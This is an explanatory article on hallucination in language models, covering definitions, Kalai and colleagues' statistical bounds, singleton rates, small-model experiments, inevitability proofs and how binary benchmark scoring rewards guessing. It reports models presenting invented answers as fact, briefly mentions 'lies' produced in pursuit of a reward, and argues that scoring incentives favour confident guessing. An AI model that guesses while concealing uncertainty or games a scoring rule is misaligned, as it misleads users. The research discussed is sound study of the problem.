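# Hallucination in AI systems: why plausible answers can hide gaps in knowledge

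## What a hallucination is and how a model produces an answer

In artificial intelligence (AI), a hallucination is a plausible but false output that a system presents as fact. People use the term mostly for large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which write text using statistical patterns learned from an enormous amount of writing. These programs have cited court cases that never took place and papers that nobody wrote.

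In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, then a leading open-source model, for the birthday of the paper's first author, OpenAI researcher Adam Tauman Kalai. The prompt asked for a day and month, and only "if you know". In three attempts in May 2025, the model answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. All three were wrong, because Kalai's birthday is in autumn. The researchers also asked ChatGPT, DeepSeek's chatbot and Meta's Llama for the title of his doctoral dissertation, and each gave a different wrong title. Only ChatGPT named the right university, Carnegie Mellon, and its year for the degree was off by one. None of the three had searched the web.

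Each of the three birthdays is a real calendar date in the format the prompt requested. A reader who saw only one would have no reason to doubt it. The most likely explanation is a knowledge gap, meaning that the model had neither learned nor received the information it needed to answer reliably, but it produced a date anyway.

Later models behaved the same way on other questions. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) describe asking GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek about an obscure abbreviation, PGGB, in November 2025. One model expanded it as "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", another as the name of an investment fund on the New York Stock Exchange, and the third as "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three were wrong, and none asked where the abbreviation came from, though a careful human assistant would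 have.

### What the definition takes in and leaves out

Definitions of hallucination vary. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) defines hallucinations as "plausible but false statements generated by language models". *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) quotes an older definition, content that is "nonsensical or unfaithful to the provided source content". This fits summaries and translations, which have a source text, but fits the birthday question poorly because the user supplied no source. Horokh and Rizzo (2026), in *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them*, their notes on a lecture Kalai gave at MIT, count any false information a language model outputs as a hallucination.

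Some researchers instead define a hallucination as output that is not grounded in the training data or the prompt. Kalai and colleagues point out that the choice of definition does not affect their proofs, which assume error-free training data, because a false statement cannot be grounded in a corpus that contains only true statements. The choice does matter with real data, since a popular myth that a model repeats from the web is false but grounded in its training data.

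That error is worth distinguishing from hallucination in the narrow sense. Farquhar and colleagues, who draw the distinction most carefully, single out answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. An answer is arbitrary if it changes with irrelevant details such as the random seed, the number that fixes the chance element in generation. When asked about the target of sotorasib, a cancer drug, a model given identical instructions sometimes correctly named the G12C variant of the KRAS protein and sometimes wrongly named G12D. They distinguish such errors from falsehoods learned from bad data, which the model repeats consistently, from "lies" that a model produces in pursuit of a reward, and from systematic failures of reasoning, where a model may have every fact it needs and still combine them wrongly.

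Farquhar and colleagues think it unhelpful to use one word for all of these errors. Kalai and colleagues do so deliberately because their mathematics covers errors in general. The narrow sense is more useful for understanding what happens when a model lacks knowledge, because different kinds of error need different remedies. Cleaner data will remove a myth the model learned, but it won't help with a birthday the data never contained. The narrow sense is hard to apply, however, because a single output is not enough to identify the kind of error. Asking again helps, but software that always selects the most likely continuation can return the same invented date every time, so a stable answer does not prove that the model learned it from its data.

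Hallucinations can also be divided by what they contradict. An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the prompt, and an extrinsic one contradicts the training data or the outside world. The birthday error is extrinsic. As an example of the intrinsic kind, Kalai and colleagues asked how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK. The word in the prompt has one D, but DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 across ten trials, and Meta AI and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did about as badly, with answers as high as 6 and 7.

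The letter-counting error came partly from the form in which the model receives text, not from a missing fact about the world. The model gets chunks such as D, EEP, SEE and K, with no direct access to the letters inside them. DeepSeek-R1, a model that writes out intermediate steps before it answers, spelled the word letter by letter and counted reliably. Spelling would not have produced Kalai's birthday. A web search might find a published birthday, but it would be little use for counting letters. Summaries can contain the same two kinds of error. The model may alter a figure, which contradicts the document, or add a false claim on a point the document never mentions.

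### One token at a time

A language model produces text in tokens, each of which is a word or a piece of a word. Given all the text so far, the model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The software around it then selects either the most probable token or a random one, with more probable tokens favoured, adds it to the text, and runs the model again. This repeats until the selected token marks the end of the answer. A setting called temperature controls how often the random draw selects less probable tokens.

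The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its steps. For a text of *n* tokens *w*₁ to *w*ₙ, that is:

*p*(*w*₁ *w*₂ … *w*ₙ) = *p*(*w*₁) × *p*(*w*₂ | *w*₁) × … × *p*(*w*ₙ | *w*₁ … *w*ₙ₋₁)

The vertical bar reads "given". Each factor is the probability of the next token given everything before it, including the user's question.

Two birthdays, with invented probabilities, illustrate this. Albert Einstein was born on 14 March, a fact that appears in many texts. Asked for his birthday, a model might give "14" a probability of 0.98 and then "03" a probability of 0.99, or about 0.97 for the whole answer. Asked for Kalai's, it might spread its probability across many dates, so that "03" gets 0.06 as the day and "07" gets 0.15 as the month, or 0.009 for the pair. In both cases the loop selects a day, then a month, and stops. The user sees "14-03" for Einstein and "03-07"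 for Kalai, but neither answer shows its probability.

A recalled date and an invented one look alike because the same procedure produces both, and the resulting text doesn't show how concentrated or scattered the probabilities were. If the model had no information about the date and spread its probability evenly over 365 dates, three independent attempts would all be wrong more than 99% of the time. On that assumption, Kalai and colleagues got the expected result.

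What about the instruction to answer only "if you know"? Within the loop it is more text for the model to take into account. It can raise the probability of a reply such as "I don't know", but that reply is also a string of tokens, and it has to win against all the dates. The basic procedure has no separate step that looks up the birthday in a record or holds back an answer for lack of one, unless developers attach a search tool or some other check. (Whether the computation inside the model carries a usable trace of the gap is a different question, and the answer is more encouraging.)

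Kalai and colleagues argue that a language model's errors come from fitting it to the distribution of language, although a particular design can add errors of its own. They reject the view that writing word by word is itself the fault. On that view, the model errs because it commits to "Adam Kalai was born on" and must then finish the sentence somehow. But any probability distribution over whole texts can be written as next-word probabilities, and human speakers also produce one word at a time. The argument is statistically sound, and it gives reason to examine the training that sets the probabilities rather than the word-by-word process.

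### Where the probabilities come from

In pretraining, the first of two broad stages of training, the model processes a very large corpus and learns to predict each token from the ones before it. The training procedure penalises the model more when it gave less probability to the token that actually came next, and adjusts it to reduce the penalty. As OpenAI notes, the corpus has no labels that mark statements as true or false, so the model learns from examples of fluent language alone. It learns truths indirectly, to the extent that people write them often and consistently. Spelling rules appear in millions of sentences, so pretraining leaves more errors on rare facts, such as a private person's birthday, which may appear once or never.

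The result is a base model, which Horokh and Rizzo describe as an initial chatbot obtained by applying the next-word predictor repeatedly. It continues text competently but makes a poor assistant. A later stage, post-training, turns it into a better one with methods that include learning from human ratings of its answers. One aim is to reduce hallucinations, for instance by making the model express uncertainty where the base model would have kept writing. Post-training changes the probabilities, but the assistant still writes its answers through the same loop, one token at a time.

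### Abstention, confidence and calibration

Abstention means declining to answer, for example by saying "I don't know" or that the information is insufficient. OpenAI lists accurate responses, errors and abstentions as the three possible outcomes of a factual question. The option to abstain undercuts the popular claim that hallucination is inevitable. Kalai and colleagues describe a trivial system that never hallucinates because it relies only on a fixed table of questions and answers and a calculator. It can give the chemical symbol for gold and add 3 and 8, but it is nearly useless because it replies "I don't know" to everything else. The practical difficulty is getting a language model to abstain when it should while keeping its breadth.

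Instead of refusing outright, an unsure model can hedge, leave out a doubtful detail or ask what the user meant. If a model asked the birthday question had learned only the season, "sometime in autumn" would have been a true answer and more useful than a refusal.

To stop at the right places, a system needs a measure of how likely its answer is to be right. That probability is its confidence, whether software extracts it from the model's internal numbers or the model writes it out in words. Confidence differs from the probability of a particular string of tokens, because the same fact can be worded in many ways. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of "Paris", "It's Paris" and "France's capital Paris". The probability is split among these wordings, but the split doesn't reflect any uncertainty about the capital of France.

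Confidence is useful only if it matches results, a property called calibration. Kalai and colleagues use the standard example of a weather forecaster, taken from the statistician A. P. Dawid. A weak test compares the forecaster's average prediction with the overall share of rainy days. Dawid's stricter test checks each level of prediction separately. About 70% of the days given a 70% chance of rain should turn out wet, and likewise for every other percentage. A language model passes the equivalent test if 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right.

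Calibration differs from accuracy. In a town where it rains on three days in ten, a forecaster who announces a 30% chance every morning is perfectly calibrated, but the forecast doesn't distinguish wet days from dry ones. Similarly, a model that gives each possible birthday a probability of 1 in 365 is calibrated, but if it has to name a date, it will be wrong 364 times out of 365. Calibration does provide a basis for abstaining. If a calibrated system declines whenever its confidence is below 90%, at least nine in ten of its remaining answers will be right. Calibration can be easier to achieve than broad knowledge. OpenAI remarks that a small model with no Māori can decline a question in Māori, while a model with some Māori has to estimate how likely its answer is to be right.

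The word "calibration" has two meanings in this literature, which causes confusion. In the theory of pretraining, it refers to how closely the model's probabilities for pieces of text match the distribution of the training text. Kalai and colleagues use this meaning in the 2026 paper when they write that a model which has learned not to hallucinate should be poorly calibrated, because it no longer reproduces the probabilities of the text it learned from. Calibration can also refer to how well a model's confidence in its answers matches how often they are correct, and the same model may still be very well calibrated in this sense.

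### The quarrel over the word, and its wider use

Few people who study these errors like the name "hallucination". Kalai and colleagues concede that the phenomenon differs fundamentally from human perceptual experience. *Confabulating instead of hallucinating in ChatGPT and generative AI errors* (2023) argues for "confabulation", which means forming false memories without meaning to deceive or knowing that they are false, because a hallucination is a sensory experience and a chatbot has no senses. Farquhar and colleagues use the same word more narrowly, for the arbitrary errors described above. The philosophers Hicks, Humphries and Slater argued in 2024 for "bullshit", in Harry Frankfurt's sense of speech produced without concern for its truth. Their best point is that a hallucinating person's perception has gone wrong, whereas a model produces false outputs by the same process as true ones,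 as the token loop shows. A Scientific American opinion article, *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes*, adds that treating programs as agents can shift blame away from the people who build and use them. Fisher (2024), in *Large language models and their big bullshit potential*, accepts that models can bullshit, in that they make claims without first assessing whether they are true, but holds that they need not if they have suitable guardrails. Pantsar and Fabry (2024), in *How Not to Talk About Chatbot Mistakes*, reject all three words because none of these mental metaphors helps us understand the mistakes better. They have a fair case, but "hallucination" is now the established term, and Farquhar and colleagues take its spread as a sign that it points to something important.

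The term "hallucination" also applies to AI systems other than chatbots. In computer vision, it once meant deliberately adding plausible detail to sharpen a low-resolution picture of a face. Researchers now also use it when a system that predicts molecules produces a convincing but wrong structure, or when a system that perceives roads detects an object that isn't there. It is an open question whether misreading a scene is the same kind of failure as inventing a birthday.

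## How pretraining leads to false statements about rare facts

A model that learns only from true sentences can still produce false ones. Kalai and colleagues prove this by connecting two tasks, writing valid statements and judging whether a statement is valid. Judging looks easier, since a model that writes only valid statements has in effect rejected every invalid one. They show how to use any language model to classify statements as valid or invalid. If the model classifies them poorly, it must also generate false statements, provided two correction terms are small.

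### From judging statements to writing them

Kalai and colleagues define a test they call the Is-It-Valid problem. They divide a finite set of plausible texts into valid texts, *V*, and errors, *E*, and assume that the training text contains no errors. Half the test items come from the training distribution, and the other half are errors picked uniformly at random.

A language model can serve as the judge because it assigns a probability to every text. The rule is to accept a text if the model gives it a probability above 1/|*E*|, where |*E*| is the number of errors, and otherwise to reject it. Let *m* be the share of test items on which this rule is wrong, and let err be the probability that the model produces an error when it generates a text. For any base model,

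err ≥ 2*m* − |*V*| / |*E*| − *δ*

The ratio |*V*| / |*E*| is the number of valid texts divided by the number of errors, so it is small when there are far more ways to be wrong than right. The calibration term, *δ*, is the gap between the total probability that the model gives to the texts the rule accepts and those texts' share of the training distribution.

The bound follows from the rule's two kinds of mistake, accepting errors and rejecting valid texts. Each accepted error has a probability above 1/|*E*|, so the fraction of errors that the rule accepts cannot exceed the model's total probability of producing them. The rejected valid texts make up some share of the training distribution, and the model gives the same total probability, to within *δ*, to everything below the threshold. At most |*V*| / |*E*| of this probability goes to valid texts, because there are only |*V*| of them and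 each gets no more than 1/|*E*|. The rest goes to errors. Valid texts and errors each make up half the test, so the fraction of errors accepted and the fraction of valid texts rejected add up to 2*m*, which gives the bound its factor of two.

Suppose a model knows nothing about a person's birthday and gives each of 365 days a probability of 1/365. This is just below the threshold of 1/364, so the rule rejects every date. It classifies all the wrong dates correctly and the true birthday incorrectly, which makes *m* one half. No date passes the threshold, so *δ* is zero. The bound is then 1 − 1/364 and the model's actual error rate is 364/365, both of which round to 99.73%.

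The general theorem extends the result to models that respond to prompts. Its ratio is the largest number of valid responses to any prompt divided by the smallest number of wrong responses to any prompt. The theorem assumes that users' prompts come from the same distribution as those in training, which Kalai and colleagues admit is unrealistic. They expect more errors where the assumption fails.

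### Why prediction keeps the calibration term small

A large *δ* would mean the bound no longer implies any errors. For example, a model might always reply "I don't know" even though the training text always states the birthday. The model gives that reply a probability of 1, but the reply never appears in the training text, so *δ* is 1. The bound then falls below zero, which is consistent with the model making no errors. The argument therefore needs a reason to expect that pretraining will not produce such a model.

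The reason is the penalty that pretraining minimises, cross-entropy, which is the average of −log *p̂*(*x*) over training texts *x*, where *p̂*(*x*) is the model's probability for the text. Suppose the texts above the threshold make up 70% of the training distribution but the model gives them only 60% of its probability. Multiplying the model's probabilities for those texts by a factor *s* slightly above 1, then rescaling all probabilities so that they total 1, would lower the penalty. At *s* = 1, the slope of the penalty has magnitude 0.1, which equals the mismatch *δ* between the two percentages. If *δ* is not close to zero, this simple adjustment would still improve the model.

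This reasoning assumes that the model is flexible enough to make such an adjustment and that training gets near a point where small changes no longer help. It does not assume that the model has learned the language well, since a model that gives every text the same probability also has a *δ* of zero. Anyone with access to a model's probabilities can measure *δ* by comparing the share of training texts that pass the threshold with the share of the model's own outputs that do. Kalai and colleagues also reprint OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4, which show that the base model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning.

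### Rare facts and the singleton rate

The bound leaves *m* unknown. For facts that follow no pattern, Kalai and colleagues estimate *m* with the Good-Turing method, which Alan Turing devised and I. J. Good published in 1953. The method estimates how likely the next observation is to be something new. Suppose a birdwatcher records 100 birds, and 20 of them belong to species she saw only once. The estimated chance that the next bird belongs to a species not yet on her list is 20%.

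The method works because two sums are almost equal. An outcome with probability *q* appears exactly once in *N* draws with probability *Nq*(1 − *q*)^(*N*−1). Dividing by *N* and adding over all outcomes gives the expected share of draws whose outcome appears only once, Σ *q*(1 − *q*)^(*N*−1). The expected probability that the next draw is new is Σ *q*(1 − *q*)^*N*. The two sums differ by at most 1/*N*.

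To apply this to facts, Kalai and colleagues assume that each question has one right answer, picked at random from equally likely candidates and independently of the answers to other questions. Each training example contains either the right answer to a question or an abstention. The singleton rate is the number of questions answered exactly once in the training data, divided by the number of training examples.

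In the supplement to the 2026 *Nature* version, Kalai and colleagues first show that the singleton rate is close to the probability that a new example will answer a question the training data never answered. A model's probabilities cannot depend on answers absent from its data, so the rest of the proof can treat each missing birthday as if it were chosen after training ended. Whichever dates the rule accepts, it will on average be wrong half the time on such a question. Doubling *m* cancels the half, so 2*m* is at least about as large as the singleton rate.

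Write *s* for the singleton rate, *N* for the number of training examples and *W* for the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. With a probability of at least 99%,

err ≥ *s* − 2/*W* − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − *δ*

The 2 is the number of valid replies, which are the right answer and "I don't know". The next term accounts for random variation in the sample. The supplement proves the formula that appeared in the 2025 version.

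Take birthdays with a singleton rate of 20%, 364 wrong dates per person and a *δ* of zero. The second term costs about half a percentage point. With a million training examples the sampling term costs 11.8 points, which leaves a guaranteed error rate of about 8%. With a hundred million it costs only 1.5 points and the guarantee rises to 18%. Kalai and colleagues also prove that an efficient algorithm can build a calibrated model whose error rate is hardly above *s*, so for large samples there is little room to improve the bound:

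| Training examples | Guaranteed minimum error rate | Rate a calibrated model can achieve |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | none | 24.1% |
| 1 million | 7.7% | 21.2% |
| 100 million | 18.0% | 20.1% |
| 10 billion | 19.3% | 20.0% |

The minimum rises with *N* only because the example holds the singleton rate fixed. More data that repeated the same birthdays would lower both the singleton rate and the minimum.

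The number of singletons indicates how many questions the data never answered. The algorithm behind the right-hand column errs only on those questions. It memorises every answer in its data, including those that appear once, so the result doesn't predict that models get singletons wrong. Real models may also fail to memorise a fact from one mention, which would add errors beyond the bound.

The singleton rate divides the number of facts that appear exactly once by the number of training examples, not by the number of distinct facts. Kalai and colleagues omit this distinction when they summarise the result by saying that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, a base model should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts. If 80 out of 100 examples give Einstein's birthday and the other 20 each give a different person's birthday, the singleton rate is 20%, though 20 of the 21 birthdays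 appear only once. Similarly, err weights each question by how often it comes up, so a model that is asked mostly about Einstein will mostly be right.

The same algorithm shows why including "I don't know" in the training text doesn't solve the problem. When the training data doesn't contain the answer to a question, the calibrated model abstains at the rate found in the training distribution for that question, and otherwise picks a date at random. Writers who mention a birthday usually know it, so they seldom abstain, and a model that matches their rate will seldom abstain either, even when the birthday is missing from its training data.

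The assumption that answers are independent and equally likely fits birthdays better than most facts. A model can partly predict a person's nationality or profession from other text, so it can make fewer errors on such facts than the rare-fact bound would imply.

### Errors with other causes

Some errors persist however often the data repeat a fact, because the model cannot represent the pattern. Kalai and colleagues illustrate this with a trigram model, an older kind of language model that predicts each word from the previous two. The model must complete "She lost it and was completely out of" and the same sentence with "He", choosing between "her mind" and "his mind". Both prompts end in "out of", so it must give them the same completion probabilities. If the two prompts are equally common, it will be wrong at least half the time.

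The bound also covers this case. Replacing *m* with the lowest error rate that any model of the same design could achieve on the validity test makes the bound apply to every model of that design. Miscounting the letters in DEEPSEEK is another example, since a model that spelled the word out counted correctly.

Unfamiliar prompts also cause errors. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the question "Which is heavier, a pound of feathers or a pound of lead?" may be rare in training text and may lead some models to answer wrongly. They suspect that unfamiliarity also contributes to errors in counting letters, though less than the model's weakness does. Some tasks, such as decrypting a message without the key, need more computation than any practical system has.

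False statements in the training text cause additional errors that the bound does not cover. Kalai and colleagues do not analyze these errors formally because they consider it obvious that a system trained on falsehoods will repeat some of them. Post-training reduces some of these errors, including common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

### A test on small models

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested an earlier version of the bound, published by Kalai and Vempala in 2024, that does not include prompts or abstentions. In that version, a model's hallucination rate is at least the singleton rate minus miscalibration and two small terms. They varied the singleton rate by drawing the number of copies of each fact from Pareto distributions of different shapes, in which a few facts are very common and most are rare.

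The first experiments used bigram models, which predict each item from the one before it. Each fact came from the film database IMDb and listed an actor, a co-star, a film, a director, a genre and a year. Each model learned from 10,000 statements and generated 10,000 more, and a generated statement counted as a hallucination if it was not in the set of true facts. As the singleton rate (the share of training statements that appeared only once) rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose roughly linearly from about 0% to about 50%.

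That is half the singleton rate. The theorem allows for this because its bound subtracts miscalibration, which also rose with the singleton rate. The result supports the direction of the relationship more than its size. Miao and Kearns treat the bound as a qualitative guide because the exact coefficients changed with the model and the data. Some errors probably come from the bigram model's short memory, since after producing "Drama" it has no access to the title when it picks the year. Miao and Kearns report that models with longer memories hallucinated less but showed the same relationship.

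For a more realistic test, they wrote 10,000 synthetic biographies, each with seven attributes such as birth date, hometown and employer. They then fine-tuned two sizes each of T5 and GPT-2 on samples of the biographies. Fine-tuning is further training of a pretrained model. Singleton rates ranged from 15.5% to 99.8%, and lower rates again led to fewer hallucinations, and also to faster learning.

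Miao and Kearns then deliberately worsened the model's calibration. With the singleton rate at 27.65%, they trained T5-small normally for two thirds of the run, then repeated 5% of the examples ten times. The hallucination rate fell by roughly 40%. Accuracy on direct questions, such as a named person's birthday, stayed near its earlier level, while a model trained without the repeats kept improving slowly. They take this as a challenge to the standard practice of removing duplicates from training data.

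The timing that helped depended on the type of model. Late repetition helped both T5 models but increased hallucination in both GPT-2 models, which improved by 8–10% with early repetition. Repetition at both stages helped none of them. Today's chatbots are more like GPT-2 than T5, so the 40% figure is a poor guide to what the method would do for them. The tests also used small models from 2019, trained on artificial biographies. Kalai and Vempala, who proved the bound that the paper tested, reviewed the paper.

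Miao and Kearns attribute the improvement to a shift in probability towards facts the model has learned with high confidence and away from statements it is uncertain about, where truths and plausible falsehoods look alike. They warn that the model may then keep bringing up the repeated facts. If so, it is more truthful partly because it says a narrower range of things.

### Whether hallucination is inevitable

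Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) argue in *Hallucination is Inevitable* that no language model can avoid hallucinating, for reasons unrelated to rare facts. They treat a model as a computable function from inputs to outputs, and the truth as another such function, *f*, which gives the one correct output for each input. By their definition, a model hallucinates if it differs from *f* on at least one input at every stage of its training.

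The proof uses a diagonal argument, a method that Georg Cantor introduced to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. It starts with any collection of models that a program can list, such as all those that finish within polynomial time, and counts every training stage of each as a separate model. It also lists all possible inputs. It then defines the correct output for input number *i* as something other than what model number *i* produces, so every model on the list is wrong at least once. To make them wrong infinitely often, it defines the correct output for input *i* as something that none of the models from 0 to *i* produces. Model 5 is then wrong on input 5 and on every later one.

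The proof is valid, but its notion of truth is artificial. Xu and colleagues construct *f* to contradict the models, and the construction has no connection to facts such as birthdays or court cases. They also give more natural examples, such as listing every string of length *n* over a two-letter alphabet. There are 2^*n* such strings, so a polynomial-time model can't list them all when *n* is large, but it could reply that the list is too long instead of giving a wrong one.

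Xu and colleagues accept that a model which never answers never hallucinates, and that a model may decline any number of questions before it answers one. They also say their theorem does not apply to a model that draws on an outside source of knowledge. This leaves a narrower claim than the one in their title, which is that a model that answers at least some unfamiliar questions without outside help will be wrong under some possible version of the truth.

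Later papers have repeated the stronger claim. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) uses the diagonal argument to call hallucination inevitable for any learning system in an open-ended domain. *Hallucination as a Computational Boundary* (2025) adds the example of asking a model for a grammatical sentence that it cannot generate, and counts silence or refusal as failure to complete the task. A refusal does fail the task, but it contains no falsehood. If hallucination means a plausible false statement, the example supports a limit on what models can do but doesn't settle whether they must hallucinate.

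Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, accept the diagonal argument but dispute its practical importance. An infinite set of inputs can have a tiny total probability. A model that failed on every question longer than a million words would fail on infinitely many questions, but hardly any user would notice. They prove that the probability of hallucination can be made arbitrarily close to zero, given enough good training data, a suitable algorithm and some knowledge of how long inputs tend to be. They conclude that when hallucination is a practical problem, the cause is the data or the algorithm.

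This is a convincing reply to Xu and colleagues, but "enough" data may be a great deal. Suzuki and colleagues do not assume that the truth has any structure, so a learner cannot count on inferring one answer from another. For arbitrary facts, it needs data that cover nearly all the questions people are likely to ask. The singleton rate indicates how far real data fall short of that coverage.

#### Breadth against validity

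Another line of theory studies whether avoiding errors reduces the variety of what an algorithm produces. It starts from a 2024 result by Kleinberg and Mullainathan. In their setup, an algorithm receives examples one at a time from an unknown set of valid strings, which is one of a countable list of candidate sets, and must produce new valid strings. They proved that some algorithm can always reach a point, after a finite time, where it makes no more errors. They also noticed that their algorithm's output gradually loses variety, and left open whether an algorithm could achieve both validity and breadth.

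Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024) showed in *On the Limits of Language Generation* that, for most collections of candidate sets, no generator can learn from true examples to produce only valid strings and also have breadth. They define breadth strictly, as the ability to produce every valid string that is not in the training data. A generator with both properties would reveal exactly which strings are valid, and so would identify the true set. But Gold and Angluin showed in the 1960s and 1970s that true examples alone are not enough to identify the set in most collections, because the learner cannot tell whether an absent string is false or has just not come up yet. The 2024 result covers every generator that works one token at a time, including current language models.

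Kalavasis and colleagues also showed that a learner given examples of invalid strings, labelled as invalid, can eventually achieve breadth without error for any countable collection. They suggest that feedback in post-training could supply such examples. The theorem is a reason to try this, but it places no limit on how many examples the learner might need, so how well the feedback would work remains unknown.

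More recent work quantifies the trade-off between breadth and error. Kleinberg and Wei measured breadth as the fraction of the valid set that an algorithm produces, and proved that one half is always achievable for countable collections. Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation*, let the algorithm keep making errors indefinitely at a limited rate. For every rate above zero, they constructed a collection that an algorithm can handle at that error rate but no lower. They also found a collection for which tolerating errors doesn't increase breadth. An algorithm can generate from it with only finitely many errors while covering a vanishing fraction of the valid strings, and no amount of hallucination raises that fraction. These collections are uncountable and purpose-built, so they show what is possible in principle but are weak evidence about English.

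They observe that an algorithm can hallucinate at a low rate and still produce a large proportion of false strings among its distinct outputs, if it repeats the true ones more often. Anyone who uses repetition in training to reduce hallucination would need to check for this.

#### What abstention changes

Kalai and colleagues reply that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models. Their bound allows a model to avoid errors on unlearnable facts, but only if its *δ* is large, as it was for the model that always answered "I don't know". In OpenAI's summary of the work, they add that no model will answer every question correctly, because some questions have no answer that anyone could find, but a model can decline to answer those.

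The reply is right. It is also consistent with the results on breadth, because a model that abstains leaves out some true statements it might have made.

Pretraining does little to teach a base model to abstain when it hasn't learned a date, because the training penalty is lowest when the model states dates as often as its sources do. The model has to learn to abstain mainly in later training, where most tests give a lucky guess more credit than "I don't know".

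## How scoring rewards guessing, and how often current models guess

Most tests of language models use binary scoring, which gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for both a wrong answer and "I don't know". A model that has no information about a person's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of guessing it, so a guess earns about 0.003 points on average, compared with 0 for "I don't know". Over 10,000 such questions, a model that always guessed would give about 27 correct answers and 9,973 false ones, and it would rank above a model that answered "I don't know" every time.

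Kalai and colleagues prove that on any question with binary scoring, a model's best guess has a higher expected score than abstaining, even when that guess is almost certainly wrong. There are finitely many possible answers and at least one earns the point, so however unsure the model is, at least one answer must have some chance of being right. Giving that answer has an expected score above zero, while abstaining scores zero.

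The proof identifies the strategy that maximises a score, but a model does not necessarily follow that strategy. Developers use benchmark scores to choose training data, algorithms and the versions they release, so over time they may select for guessing. This is plausible, but Kalai and colleagues argue it from incentives and did not test it by training models under different scoring rules. They also concede in their summary for OpenAI that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations.

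### The survey of ten benchmarks

Kalai and colleagues examined ten benchmarks from four prominent leaderboards in 2025 and found that nine used binary scoring. GPQA and MMLU-Pro are multiple-choice exams with no "I don't know" option. SWE-bench gives a model a real software problem and checks whether its patch passes a set of tests, so a failed patch and an answer of "I found no fix" both score zero. The others included tests of competition mathematics and multistep reasoning, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions.

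The exception was WildBench, in which a language model grades replies to real users' messages from 1 to 10. Even there, a guess may score higher than an admission of ignorance. Under the grading instructions, a reply that does not help the user solve the problem gets 3 or 4, which could describe "I don't know", while a fair reply that contains factual errors or hallucinations gets 5 or 6. Several of the other benchmarks also use language models as graders, and these sometimes accept long wrong answers, so even a wrong guess can earn credit.

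Ten benchmarks are a small sample, and Kalai and colleagues picked them for their influence. Some tests do reward abstention. HELM, the Stanford collection behind one of the four leaderboards, includes a bias test in which the model is given a description of a Christian and a Muslim running from a bombing and is asked who planted the bomb. The correct answer is that nobody can tell from the description. But HELM contains hundreds of evaluations, and its main leaderboard shows only five. Developers also report results for a similarly short list of benchmarks. For example, Google reported results on GPQA, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam in its document for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

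Humanity's Last Exam also reports how badly calibrated each model is, but Kalai and colleagues argue that this does not measure hallucination, because a model that answered every question wrongly with 0% confidence in each answer would be perfectly calibrated.

### Charging for wrong answers

A penalty for errors removes the incentive to guess blindly. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0, and a wrong answer costs *L* points. If the model's confidence is *p*, the expected score from answering is

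*p* − (1 − *p*)*L*

This is above zero only when *p* is greater than *L*/(1 + *L*). An examiner who wants answers only above a threshold *t*, which Kalai and colleagues call a confidence target, can therefore work backwards and set the penalty at

*L* = *t*/(1 − *t*)

The penalty for a wrong answer is 1 at a confidence threshold of 50%, 3 at 75%, and 9 at 90%. (The 2025 version of the paper prints 2 for the 75% threshold, but its own formula gives 3, as does the *Nature* version.) With a penalty of 3, an answer at 60% confidence has an expected score of 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so the model should abstain. At 80% confidence, the expected score is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2, so it should answer.

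The examiner can get the same result without negative marks by giving *t* points for an abstention, 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. At *t* = 0.75, the answer with 60% confidence earns 0.6 points on average, less than the 0.75 for abstaining. Human exams have long deducted marks for wrong answers. India's JEE and NEET entrance exams do so, and the American SAT did in earlier years.

Binary scoring can hide large differences in how often models give wrong answers. In September 2025, Kalai and colleagues compared two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, OpenAI's benchmark of 4,326 short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, was slightly more accurate, answering 24% of the questions correctly compared with 22% for gpt-5-thinking-mini. But o4-mini answered 75% incorrectly and abstained on 1%, while gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 26% incorrectly and abstained on 52%. If each correct answer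 earned one point and each error lost one, o4-mini would score −51 per 100 questions and gpt-5-thinking-mini −4.

A later run suggests that o4-mini had scored higher because it guessed more. For the *Nature* paper, Kalai and colleagues tested o4-mini and GPT-5-mini on the same questions, with and without an instruction to make a best guess. Without the instruction, GPT-5-mini scored 16.0% and o4-mini 20.6%. With it, GPT-5-mini almost stopped abstaining and scored 21.8%, while o4-mini scored 20.2%. GPT-5-mini's error rate also rose, from 20.8% to 76.7%. If its other answers stayed the same, fewer than one in ten of the extra answers were right, so it had mostly abstained on questions it would have answered wrongly.

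### Stating the penalty in the question

The right penalty for a wrong answer depends on the use. Kalai and colleagues contrast an invented expansion of an acronym, which does little harm, with an invented weight limit for a lift. If a benchmark applies a penalty without announcing it, the size of the penalty can determine whether a cautious model outscores a bold one, and developers can argue that the choice is unfair. Kalai and colleagues propose "open-rubric" evaluations, which state the scoring rule in the prompt. For example, a prompt might include the rule that errors lose 3 points, or that an abstention earns 75% credit. One model could then do best under every rule by guessing when errors carry no penalty and holding back when the penalty is high.

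Kalai and colleagues want developers to add such rules to the benchmarks they already use, including SWE-bench. Specialised hallucination tests exist, but according to Stanford's 2025 AI Index, they "have struggled to gain traction". A good result on one of these tests matters little if the caution that earned it lowers the model's scores on other benchmarks.

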